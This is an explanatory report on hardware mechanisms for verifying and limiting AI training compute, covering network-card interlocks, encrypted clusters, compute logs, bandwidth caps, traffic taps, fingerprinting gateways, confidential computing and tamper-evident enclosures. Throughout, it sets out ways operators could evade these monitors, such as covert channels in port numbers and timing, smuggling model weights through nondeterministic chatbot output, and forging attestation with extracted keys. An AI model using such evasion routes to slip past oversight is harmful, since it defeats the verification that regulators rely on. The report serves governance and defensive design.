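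A cluster has fewer switches than NICs, but switches are easier to get around. An operator could run a cable directly between two servers, or add a bridge that joins two supposedly separate clusters. A server's traffic to the cluster network passes through its NIC. If the NIC encrypts that traffic, a bridge would only carry data that the other cluster cannot decrypt.

Existing NICs have much of what an interlock needs. Nvidia's ConnectX-8 has programmable processors and encryption circuits, and handles up to 100 gigabytes per second. Amazon's Nitro cards use the same position in the server to keep cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon also fits its own NICs to its NVL72 racks, so a company other than Nvidia can replace this component. However, the largest cloud companies have built their own systems for managing and encrypting their networks, and Petrie and Aarne expect that replacing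 these would be costly.

An interlock in the NIC can treat the GPU as a black box, so the verifier needs to know much less about the GPU's secret design. However, an operator could remove the interlock, as with the separate secure processor in the 2024 design. Inspectors might notice the removal, which could be enough for verification, but enforcement would require an enclosure or cryptographic pairing with the GPU.

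### Forming an encrypted cluster

Petrie and Aarne propose a procedure called encrypted cluster formation, which controls which devices can work together. It uses two kinds of encryption. In the first, anyone can encrypt a message to a device with its public key, but the device needs its private key to decrypt the message. This method is slow, so the devices use it only to exchange short session keys. They then encrypt the bulk of the data with the session keys, using a much faster method.

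1. The operator declares the network, listing every device in the job and which devices may send data to which.
2. The secure processor in each NIC reads the declaration and makes a list of the devices it has to send data to.
3. It obtains their public keys. In one version, it asks an outside authority, which can refuse or can limit the bandwidth or duration of the connection. In the other, it looks up the keys in a table stored on the device, and nobody has to give permission.
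4. It generates a random session key, which it will use to encrypt everything it sends.
5. It encrypts a copy of the session key with each partner's public key and sends out the copies.
6. Each partner decrypts its copy and can check that the sender has approval too.
7. The partner loads the session key into its own encryption circuits, and can now read what the sender transmits.

If an operator secretly wired another 1,000 GPUs into the network, those GPUs would have no session keys and could not read the traffic. In the version with an outside authority, the authority would also learn the size and layout of every cluster before the job began, without needing to know anything about the model.

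Each sender uses one session key for all its partners, because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. If 16,000 devices all communicated with one another, they would need 16,000 session keys, compared with about 128 million if every pair had its own. But an attacker who broke into one device would obtain the keys of every device that sends data to it, and could read or forge their messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their recent traffic with their private keys. This would expose forgeries, but the attacker could still read the data.

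Some switches complicate the procedure because they add up results from several GPUs as the data passes through, which reduces traffic. They cannot do this with data they cannot decrypt, so they would have to become trusted devices too.

The procedure also depends on an accurate list of public keys. Manufacturers usually supply such lists, but parties to a treaty might not trust the manufacturer. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production publish its own list, so that anyone can compare the lists.

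So far this is only a design. It relies on ordinary technology, and Amazon already encrypts traffic between its cloud servers, but the procedure still has to be shown to work on a real cluster of thousands of devices, some of which fail and need replacing during a run.

### Adding up the computation behind a model

Once the devices can recognise each other's messages, they can exchange the signed receipts of the 2024 design. Petrie and Aarne propose that each device keep a log with a separate entry for every GPU that has contributed, so that the same work isn't counted twice. When a device receives a new log, it adds any entries it lacks and, if both logs list the same GPU, keeps the higher number.

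Suppose GPU A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to GPU B, and the two then continue working on it together:

| Event | Log attached to the latest result | Total from the log | Simple running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B receives the result and performs 1,000 more | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
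| A performs 500 more and sends the result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 | 8,500 |

The GPUs performed 3,500 operations, but the running total reaches 8,500 because each GPU adds the other's total to its own. The other's total already includes the GPU's own earlier work, so the GPU counts that work again. In a real run with thousands of exchanges, the error would soon make the figure meaningless.

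At about 28 bytes per entry, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million GPUs, and less than half a megabyte for the 16,000 used to train Llama 3. A full record of the operations would be much harder to manage. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that it would grow by 10 kilobytes a second for each GPU, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 GPUs.

A log can also go out of date while the GPU is still sending the result it describes. The device could declare some extra operations in advance and stop the transmission if the GPU performs more than that. This makes the total slightly too high, but the error does not build up, because the other devices keep the highest figure instead of adding them up.

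Every GPU has to start with empty memory, because it could otherwise hold an earlier model that has no record. The operator would therefore switch each GPU off long enough to clear its memory, and its log would start from zero.

An operator could still cheat by bringing in the results of another run disguised as training data. One defence is to have an auditor inspect the data and sign a fingerprint of it, called a hash. Another is to accept only data whose hash the verifier has already held for some time. Suppose each run may use at most 10²⁶ operations, and outside data has to wait three months. To reach 10²⁷, an operator would have to chain ten runs with nine waits between them, which add up to 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30.) The delay would also inconvenience honest developers, who could not train on last week's conversations with users.

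The biggest weakness of a NIC here is that it cannot count the operations inside its GPU. It has to rely on the GPU's own counters, the instructions it receives or an estimate from its power draw, and an operator might be able to interfere with any of these. A cautious verifier could instead assume that every GPU always runs at full speed. If the GPUs actually ran at 40% of capacity, this would overstate their work by a factor of 2.5, and their owner would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations after performing only 4 × 10²⁵.

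### What encryption would cost

The 2024 estimate of 3% for NVLink covered encryption alone. Petrie and Aarne add authentication, which lets the receiver detect any changes to the data. They allow about 50 operations per byte for encryption and 25 for authentication, so the share of an H100's computing power that a connection would use is:

share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Connection | Data per second | Operations needed per second | Share of an H100 |
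|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe, towards the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 9.6 × 10¹² | About 0.5% |
| NVLink, to nearby GPUs | 900 gigabytes | 6.75 × 10¹³ | About 3% |
| The GPU's own memory | 3 terabytes | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | About 11% |

(Their printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but the 0.5% they give is correct for 128 gigabytes.)

These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but 0.5% is below the 1–2% overhead that Petrie and Aarne think operators would normally tolerate, which makes the NIC an attractive place for an interlock. The overhead on the GPU could be even lower, because modern NICs have their own encryption circuits. Encrypting NVLink would take nine times the capacity of a ConnectX-8 for every GPU.

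Encryption need not add much delay. The usual method, AES-GCM, combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender can prepare before the data arrives. However, the H100's existing encryption for PCIe slows traffic, so a design that is fast in theory may be slow in practice.

If full encryption would take too many resources, the devices could authenticate a random sample of the data. The devices secretly agree which blocks will carry a genuine signature, and the sender attaches meaningless bits to the rest so that an attacker cannot tell which are which. If the receiver checks one block in 100, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99% chance of going undetected, but altering 500 blocks reduces that chance to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The devices could always authenticate the most important messages, such as receipts. Anyone tapping the cable could still read the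 data, and Petrie and Aarne warn that guarantees based on such checks are much harder to reason about.

### Fast links for approved groups only

A regulator may not need to know what a cluster is computing if the cluster is too small to train a dangerous model. RAND's 2024 report on hardware-enabled mechanisms proposed a "Fixed Set", in which chips can exchange data quickly within an approved group, or pod, but only slowly with chips outside it. The US Commerce Department had asked for comments on a proposal that limited this slower communication to 1 gigabyte per second.

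In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues sketch how guaranteeable chips could apply the rule. By default, each chip communicates slowly with everything. When a user asks for a cluster, the chips confirm with one another which chips belong to it and check that the cluster's total computing power is below a threshold. They then allow fast links between members. The limit on outside traffic could apply to the average over several days, so users can load data quickly at the start of a job and remove results at the end. Fast backups could be exempt if only the same cluster can decrypt them.

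An advantage of the rule is that it leaves small users alone. Petrie and colleagues suggest exempting small clusters from every other rule and letting owners return to this minimal rule if they object to later updates. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, suggests selling chips in fixed sets with limited bandwidth to prevent unauthorised training abroad.

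A much weaker limit did not stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from training its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters. US export controls kept DeepSeek from buying H100s, so it used H800s, which have about half the NVLink bandwidth. It trained V3 on 2,048 of them in 56 days, partly by scheduling communication to overlap with computation.

A limit of 1 gigabyte per second is far stricter and would severely slow ordinary training across pods. If several pods each held a copy of a model the size of the largest Llama 3 model, each pod would take more than 13 minutes to send 810 gigabytes of changes. In ordinary training, pods might have to send that much every second.

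Low-communication training avoids most of these exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. If a step takes one second and the sites exchange results every 500 steps, they have more than eight minutes for each exchange. If they also compress the changes to half a byte per parameter, each site sends about 200 gigabytes, which takes under three and a half minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. The sites could continue training while they send the data, so the limit would hardly slow them down. The model might learn less from each step, but how much less at this scale is uncertain.

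Ansari reports that startups have used such methods to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Most of these connections are slower than 1 gigabyte per second, so the proposed limit would not have stopped the training. The models were only about a fortieth the size of the largest Llama 3 model, so it is uncertain whether the methods would work for frontier models. But the rule is meant to last as long as the chips do, so it isn't safe to assume the methods won't work at that scale.

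The limit also has to apply to the pod as a whole rather than to each chip. If each chip could send 1 gigabyte per second, a pod of 1,000 chips could send the full 810 gigabytes in under a second.

A regulator could set a much lower limit for pods that only run chatbots. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) assumes that one GPU can produce about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, a second. A token takes less than 3 bytes, so 1,000 GPUs would produce at most 6 megabytes of text a second. At that speed, even the compressed 200 gigabytes would take more than nine hours to send. Pods that produce video or run scientific simulations would need more bandwidth, and their owners would want exemptions.

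Ansari considers limits built into chips speculative. Limits in external network equipment could come sooner. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate large-scale computing. Until someone does that analysis, a Fixed Set seems more likely to make large unauthorised training runs slower and more awkward than to prevent them.

### Inside the rack

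Even a fully trusted NIC cannot monitor traffic that doesn't pass through it. In an NVL72 rack, data that the GPUs send one another over NVLink bypasses the NICs. Nvidia gives the rack's total NVLink capacity as 130 terabytes per second. The rack's 72 cluster-network NICs can carry 50 gigabytes per second each, or 3.6 terabytes per second in total, which is less than 3% of the NVLink capacity. NVLink usually connected only eight GPUs in older H100 servers, so the number of GPUs that can exchange data without using a NIC has grown ninefold.

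An operator could work unseen inside a single rack, but a frontier training run has to use many racks, and their traffic has to cross a network that someone can watch. If each GPU performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible rate for Blackwell in training, one rack would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ in a year. It would need more than four years to reach 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A single rack could still fine-tune an existing model for a forbidden purpose without sending anything through those NICs.

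A NIC could try to inspect GPU memory by copying samples of it. Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might fake the data, because it passes through other components on the way to the NIC. When they wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing also blocked outside devices from reading GPU memory.

A trusted NVLink switch could monitor much more of the traffic between GPUs than a trusted NIC could. Baker and colleagues consider monitoring at this level very difficult, because NVLink is proprietary and the equipment would have to keep up with terabytes of data per second. It would also require Nvidia's help, which retrofitting a NIC was supposed to avoid.

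Controls in the cluster network's NICs also don't cover the second network, which carries stored data and internet traffic. An operator could use this second network to move results between racks, so a complete interlock would have to cover both.

### Taps that only listen

An interlock has to forward all data at full speed, so a fault in it can stop the cluster. A network tap only copies the traffic, so it cannot block anything, but a fault in it need not disrupt anyone's work.

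Baker and colleagues sketch how a verifier could use taps to check an operator's account of what a cluster has been doing:

1. The verifier and operator inspect the taps together, then install them on every GPU or, more realistically, every server. Seals reveal any later tampering.
2. The taps record random samples of the data going in and out, including the kernels that tell the GPUs what to do. Cameras and inspections help make sure that no data takes another route.
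3. The samples go to a separate set of computers that both sides have secured. The verifier reruns some of the kernels there to check that the instructions really do what the operator says they do.
4. The verifier compares the samples with the code the operator has declared, to check that the cluster ran that code and nothing else.

Baker and colleagues call the last step an unsolved problem. The verifier could predict the kernels and data that the declared code should produce, or try to reconstruct the code from the recorded kernels. Either approach would have to work even if the operator deliberately writes confusing code. Taps provide less evidence the farther they are from the GPUs. Those outside the server might only be good enough to support another method, such as rerunning parts of the declared training.

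The amount of data is another difficulty. A tap on a connection running at 100 gigabytes per second would collect 8.6 petabytes a day. Keeping only one byte in every thousand would still leave 8.6 terabytes a day per tap, and a large cluster would need thousands of taps.

Encryption protects the operator's secrets but makes the taps useless unless somebody shares the keys. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys only to computers that the operator supervises, or switching off confidential computing during ordinary work. A cluster formed with flexHEG's encryption would have the same problem, so a verifier using both methods would have to plan from the start for access to the session keys.

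If the taps could also send data, a verifier might be able to use them to check that a cluster has no room for a hidden model. The verifier would fill most of the GPUs' memory with random data and then ask for it back. A GPU that quickly returned all of it could have held little else in memory. Without a time limit, the operator could keep the random data on a disk and use the memory for something else.

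Nobody has yet demonstrated the full protocol. Taps for ordinary networks are on sale, but Baker and colleagues list suitable taps and the software to analyse their recordings as open research problems.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

Cankaya and colleagues would monitor the connections between the data centre and the outside world, where there is far less traffic. They estimate that 100,000 GPUs serving chatbots would send out about 40 gigabytes per second, even with 200 bytes of packaging around every token. A single ConnectX-8 can carry more than twice that.

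A gateway on these connections hashes all the content passing in either direction and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it, which goes to a secure facility that neither side can use to steal the other's secrets. Computers there rerun the work and check that it produces the same output and hash. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much data there was in total.

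Even with hashes, an operator could hide messages in the technical details of the traffic. For example, the sender can often choose an internet connection's port number. If port 5000 meant 0 and port 5001 meant 1, 1,000 connections a second would carry about 10 megabytes of secret data a day. The gateway therefore overwrites these details with random numbers. It also holds data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between messages could carry a code too.

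The unusual part of the design is that the two sides do not have to agree on a processor that both trust. They can check each other's equipment instead:

- For the random numbers, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can control the result.
- For the hashes, a passive optical splitter diverts part of the light in the fibre that leads to the verifier. The operator can use it to confirm that the fibre carries the expected hashes and nothing more.
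- The operator's own device controls the timing of the hashes, so that the verifier's equipment cannot send hidden signals. Another splitter lets the verifier confirm that this device has not changed them.

A splitter is a simple piece of glass with no software, so it is much easier to inspect than a chip. The design therefore suits rivals such as the United States and China better than a secure processor developed by one of them.

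The verifier might still try to guess the data behind a hash. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could compute the hashes of all 200,000 or so possible tokens and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out a meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing many messages at once.

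Storage would be affordable. In the worst-case estimate, the operator would have to keep 1,260 petabytes a year, filling 45,000 hard drives that cost about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, and compression could greatly reduce the storage cost.

The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. Rerunning a model does not always give exactly the same words, because tiny rounding differences can change which token it picks. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatches, and an operator could use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits per token:

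200,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens per second × 0.1 bits = 40 million bits per second

That is 5 megabytes a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is busy and the operator controls every answer. Software that makes a model's output exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and DeepSeek has released such software for one of its large models.

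The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving. It does not directly detect the work, so an operator could train a secret model and keep it inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps on the internal network to look for hidden work. Very short results could still get out, and some would be valuable, such as the location of a flaw in a widely used program. The design also depends on inspectors having found every other cable and radio transmitter in the building.

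Cankaya and colleagues have only simulated the gateway, in Python. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have built devices that clean up traffic at that speed, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of specialised taps to record trades. Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

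## Controls in server controllers and host processors

A trusted network card has to keep up with all the data that GPUs exchange. Every AI server already has two other components that could govern several GPUs without handling that traffic: the management controller, which manages the server's hardware, and the host processor, which gives the GPUs their work.

### The management controller

Data-centre staff use the baseboard management controller (BMC) to manage a server remotely. It reads temperatures, power draw and fault reports, and it can turn the server off even if the main processors have crashed. A controller supplied by a verifier could send these readings over the separate management network and cut the power to any server without a current operating licence.

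An NVL72 rack needs one controller for each tray of four GPUs, so a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would need 4,000 new controllers, compared with 16,000 new NICs. Petrie and Aarne consider the controller a relatively simple place for a secure processor, partly because the GPUs' speed doesn't depend on it. The NVL72's plug-in module is about 10% smaller than the DC-SCM standard specifies, but it has the same electrical connections, so a company could probably adapt one design to many kinds of server.

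However, because the module is easy to install, an operator could also easily remove it, so using it for enforcement would again require pairing it cryptographically with the GPUs. The controller also relies on sensors elsewhere on the board, so an operator could leave it in place and feed it false readings.

Attackers can also use a controller to reach a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a security study of Nvidia's H100, lists the BMC among the routes an attacker could use to change a GPU's settings. A verifier might configure GPUs through the same route, but so might an operator who had broken into the verifier's controller.

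### A secure processor on a plug-in card

Temperature and power readings reveal little about a computation. A secure processor on a PCIe card could observe it much more directly. Each NVL72 tray has eight PCIe slots for drives, and some may be empty. Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read GPU memory directly, so a card in one of these slots could copy parts of the model during training. A DC-SCM also connects over PCIe and might be able to do the same.

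Petrie and Aarne describe a use for such copies that Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. The card takes snapshots of the memory at random moments and keeps only their hashes. Later, the developer gives an auditor the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. The auditor checks that the snapshots match the hashes and that the explanation is true.

A clean snapshot of a GPU's memory is hard to take because the memory can change during the copy. Even at PCIe's full 128 gigabytes per second, copying an H100's 80 gigabytes takes about 0.6 seconds, and the GPU could rewrite its whole memory more than 20 times in that time. The GPU would have to pause, or the card would have to copy only the parts that were not changing.

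Like a NIC that copies GPU memory, the card cannot verify that the data is genuine. A sophisticated operator could replace a component between the GPU and the card with a device that returns data from a harmless program. The operator's software also helps set which parts of the memory the card can read, so it could direct the card to a decoy model while the GPU trained another.

An encrypted connection between the card and the GPU would make false answers much harder to insert. Nvidia's confidential computing already encrypts PCIe traffic, but Asad and Grunseid (2026) report in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that enabling it blocks all direct transfers between GPU memory and a network card. A newer standard called TDISP could help by letting a protected system admit a device after checking its identity, but the servers Asad and Grunseid tested did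 not yet support it.

### Recording work on the host processor

The host processor sends the GPUs their kernels and data, so software on the host can observe the work without reading GPU memory. However, the operator controls the host.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to solve this problem. On Intel and AMD server processors, a TEE can be a confidential virtual machine, which contains an operating system and its programs. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the rest of the host cannot obtain. Nvidia's confidential computing extends this protection to the GPU.

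Checking software inside such a machine could keep a signed record of everything it sends to the GPUs. Petrie and Aarne name two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were developing records of this kind in 2025. A typical design would work like this:

1. During manufacturing, the CPU and GPU each receive a secret key. On an H100, the key is stored in fuses that only one of the chip's security processors can read. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key.
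2. When the confidential virtual machine starts, the CPU computes a hash of the software it loads. The GPU does the same for its own firmware.
3. Each chip signs its hashes in an attestation report. The software checks the GPU's report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
4. The software creates a session key for signing the record. The CPU includes a fingerprint of this key in its own report, so that nobody can substitute another key.
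5. Whenever the developer loads code or training data, the software hashes it, adds the hash to a log and signs the entry.
6. The developer gives an auditor the log, the code and the data. The auditor checks the signatures and the manufacturers' certificates, and recomputes the hashes to make sure that nothing has changed.
7. The auditor then reads the code to find out whether the work broke the rule.

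The last two steps expose the developer's secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers could keep the logs themselves, like an aircraft's black box, and hand them over only after an incident. Regulators could also receive them after a delay, when the secrets are worth less. Alternatively, a program inside the TEE, perhaps a language model, could inspect the code and sign a certificate that gives only the result.

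### What the record proves

A valid record is evidence that genuine chips ran particular software on particular data. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version of the technology, stresses that attestation proves which code a machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the logging program had a bug that let a developer load code without creating a log entry, every signature in the log would still be valid.

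The record also covers only the time when the checking software was running. An operator can restart the server without confidential computing, load ordinary software and train a forbidden model, with the GPUs working just as well and usually a little faster.

Nvidia's software links attestation to use. According to Nvidia's operations guide, the driver tracks whether the system has passed attestation, and it will not load if someone later sets this "ready-state" to zero. This feature helps customers protect their own work, but it does not stop an owner from choosing a different set-up.

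A regulator could use the records to enforce rules by making operating licences depend on them. Suppose each licence lets a GPU run for a week, and the regulator renews it only if the records account for the whole previous week. An operator that trained in secret would then have at most a week before its GPUs stopped, about an eighth of the time Meta took to train its largest Llama 3 model. This works only if the GPU's firmware reliably enforces the licence and the operator can't forge the records.

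### From one GPU to a whole rack

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, Nvidia's confidential computing was an early release for single servers with Intel or AMD processors. It did not work across several servers, or with the Grace processors in NVL72 racks. Nvidia has since extended it considerably.

| System | What one protected environment can cover | Main limitation for a verifier |
|---|---|---|
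| H100 and H200 | One GPU, or all eight in a server | With eight GPUs, the traffic between them is unencrypted |
| B200 | Up to eight GPUs | Large training runs need many servers |
| Grace Blackwell NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs, in a newly announced mode | The customer controls the host's software |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs | Large training runs need many racks |

Confidential computing on the H100 at first protected one GPU at a time. Nvidia then added a Protected PCIe mode, which puts eight GPUs and four NVLink switches under a single confidential virtual machine. This mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to avoid slowing the GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 also leaves its high-bandwidth memory unencrypted, and that Blackwell encrypts both the memory and the NVLink traffic. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for confidential computing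 on one GPU or several.

Nvidia says its Vera Rubin platform provides the first TEE that covers a whole rack. The Confidential Computing Summit (2026) programme lists a June talk by Nvidia on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. On 21 October 2026, Nvidia announced a mode called Confidential Bare Metal for the older Grace Blackwell racks, according to the software company Super Protocol (2026).

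Confidential Bare Metal has no confidential virtual machine to separate the customer's work from the host. Customers build and secure the host's operating system themselves. In Nvidia's documentation for this kind of set-up, the trusted group includes the customer's administrators but not the owner of the infrastructure. That suits an AI company that rents a rack and doesn't trust the rack's owner. It is less suited to checking on the AI company, because a verifier would have to approve everything on the host rather than just one program in a protected compartment.

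Even a TEE that spans a whole rack covers only a small part of a frontier training run, so an auditor would have to combine records from hundreds of racks.

### What confidential computing costs

Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same work on eight B200 GPUs with confidential computing on and off. Confidential computing slowed inference by about 1–3% when the software was well configured. With software that had not been adapted, the slowdown was 30–40%, mainly because the software could no longer copy results back from the GPU while the GPU kept computing.

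Training slowed down more. For a model with 41 billion parameters, one step took 15.8 seconds instead of 13.95, or 13% longer. With 8-bit numbers, which make the arithmetic faster, the step took 24% longer. Almost all the extra time went on encrypting the data that the GPUs sent one another, and the arithmetic did not slow down.

Petrie and Aarne's estimates of what operators would tolerate suggest that the cost for inference is not an obstacle, but that imposing the cost for training would need strong political support. Most proposed rules are about training.

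Confidential computing could slow training across several servers even more, although Asad and Grunseid did not measure this. It blocks direct transfers between GPUs and NICs, so data has to pass through the host's memory. The encrypted route to that memory carries about 10 gigabytes per second for each GPU, a fifth of what each NIC in an NVL72 can handle. TDISP could remove this bottleneck too.

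Confidential computing also turns off the GPU's detailed profiling tools, because they could leak secrets. Checking software would therefore have to rely mainly on the code and data it sends to the GPUs, with few measurements of what the GPUs do with them.

### Physical attacks on server TEEs

All of these records depend on the chips' signing keys staying secret. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix announced that they had extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors whose security was fully up to date.

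Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, attached a device to the connection between a processor and its memory and studied the encrypted data that passed through it. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. The attack also required control of the server's operating system, which an owner already has.

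With a stolen key, researchers could sign attestation reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU, by presenting another computer's report as their own. An operator who did this could produce a convincing record of a training run that never happened.

Chuang and colleagues also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 server chips, which have a newer defence against this type of attack. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the findings came only weeks after two others, Battering RAM and WireTap.

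Existing processors will probably stay vulnerable. They encrypt memory so that the same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result, which gives an attacker patterns to study. Intel indicated to Chuang and colleagues that it could not change this with an update. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware change.

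The manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks like these. Gu and colleagues point out that Nvidia's claims also exclude sophisticated attacks, such as opening a chip's package to probe the connections inside. They add that confidential computing does not guarantee that a machine will keep working, so an operator can always shut it down.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a secret that an older generation of AMD server processors uses to derive its attestation keys.

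A verifier can make key theft less useful by keeping a register of processors. Without a register, an operator could use a single stolen key to sign reports for any number of machines. The manufacturer's certificate links each key to a particular chip, so the verifier could demand a separate report from every registered processor. An operator with 16,000 GPUs in eight-GPU servers would then have to tamper with up to 2,000 servers. That would be hard for a company to hide, but a state might be able to.

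### Outsiders and owners

Confidential computing is mainly for customers who want to run private work on someone else's servers. They worry about hackers, other customers and the cloud company's software, and they rely on the company's guards and locks to protect the hardware.

Some recent defences build on this arrangement. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for each processor it manages, and customers compare the certificate with the processor's attestation report. The check adds about 5 milliseconds. It prevents criminals from passing off a server in their garage as one in a guarded data centre. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, and AMD has one for cloud companies. All three schemes assume the organisation running the server is trustworthy, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. Under a rule about AI training, however,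 the organisation itself may be the attacker.

Cloud companies' own security hardware relies on a similar assumption. Google designed its first Titan security chips in 2014 and uses them in servers, network equipment and other data-centre devices. Google's *Titan hardware chip* (2025) explains that Titan prevents a server's main processor from starting until it has checked the signature on the processor's firmware. Titan can do the same for a management controller or an AI accelerator. Each chip generates its own secret during manufacturing, in a room with no people in it, and Google stores the matching public key in a registry so that its systems can later confirm that a server contains a genuine Titan.

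Amazon's Nitro system moves security-sensitive work from the host processor to a separate card. Petrie and Aarne say that other companies use similar strategies but publish less about them.

Titan and Nitro are good evidence that separate security hardware can work in large data centres without disrupting normal operation. Titan already has much of what a licensing scheme would need, including the ability to keep a processor from starting and a register of genuine chips. Making it check for a licence as well as a signature would be a fairly small technical step. But Titan protects Google from attackers and was not designed to protect anyone else from Google, which owns the servers, runs the register and controls the keys that sign Titan's firmware.

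Google's experience also supports building the checker into the main processor. Some of its newer designs use an integrated root of trust because attackers with physical access can tamper with the connection between a standard security chip and the processor it protects.

An owner has many advantages over an outsider. It can open its servers without breaking in, practise on spare ones and try again after every failure. It controls the power supply and the network, and decides which security updates to install. It also only has to make sure that inspectors find nothing wrong, rather than get secrets out of a guarded building unnoticed, as a thief must.

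These controls, like a GPU's own power readings, are therefore most useful when the suspect rents the hardware, because a cloud customer can't attach a device to the memory or replace the management controller. When the suspect is a company with its own data centre, Petrie and Aarne think TEE-based records may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because the company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat them. Between states, they think such records can provide some verification while developers work on more trustworthy hardware. They would supplement the records with evidence of tampering, independent sensors and the work of intelligence agencies.

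## Enclosures that reveal or punish tampering

Researchers stole keys from Intel's server processors by attaching a device to the memory of a machine they controlled. An accelerator's owner could do the same in private. The owner could also unplug a trusted network card, move a power probe, or disturb a chip's voltage while the chip checks a signature. Every mechanism described so far fails if the owner can alter the hardware undetected, so all of them need some physical protection.

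Tampering with a tamper-evident enclosure leaves a lasting trace that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects tampering as it happens and immediately erases the hardware's keys or disables the hardware.

| Mechanism | Example of tampering | Protection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence in firmware | Disturbing the voltage during the signature check | A response, unless inspectors can examine the chip later |
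| Built-in secure processor | Cutting or rejoining circuits on the die | Evidence for signed receipts, a response for enforcement |
| Power meter | Moving the probe or adding an unmetered cable | Evidence |
| Network card or management controller | Removing it or feeding it false data | Evidence for verification, a response for enforcement |
| Records from the host processor | Stealing the signing keys | Evidence, ideally with erasure of the keys |

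Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering sufficient for verification, as long as nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcement has to work without an inspector present, so the enclosure must respond to tampering itself. Evidence is enough for a power meter, which can't enforce anything. Whether it is enough for a firmware licence depends on who has the chip. A cloud company that expects inspections may leave the chip alone if tampering would show, but evidence won't deter a smuggler who will never be inspected.

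### Seals and cameras

The simplest methods come from the monitoring of nuclear materials, where inspectors rely on seals and round-the-clock cameras. Data centres usually have cameras already.

A seal is useful only if a cheat can't replace it with a copy. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a design study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests setting a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. The auditor records the particles' positions and checks at each inspection that they still match. This would reveal tampering after manufacture, but not a flaw planted in the factory.

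Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken. They still think it would be hard to break the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing, especially if several kinds of protection overlap. The cameras need protection too, since an operator could otherwise show inspectors a recording of an empty corridor. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by FAR.AI, proposes tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

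Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evidence methods to accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that operators could start using the result within one to three years.

### Meshes and radio sensors

A tamper-responsive enclosure usually has a fine conductor winding back and forth through its walls. A circuit inside constantly measures the conductor's resistance or capacitance. Drilling through the wall breaks or distorts the conductor, which changes the reading and causes the circuit to trigger the tamper response.

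A battery keeps the sensors running when someone disconnects the power. In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues also have the loss of battery power trigger the response, since an attacker could otherwise wait for the battery to run down. Additional sensors can detect radiation, lasers, voltage glitches and sudden changes in temperature. Several sensors around the enclosure should each be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one.

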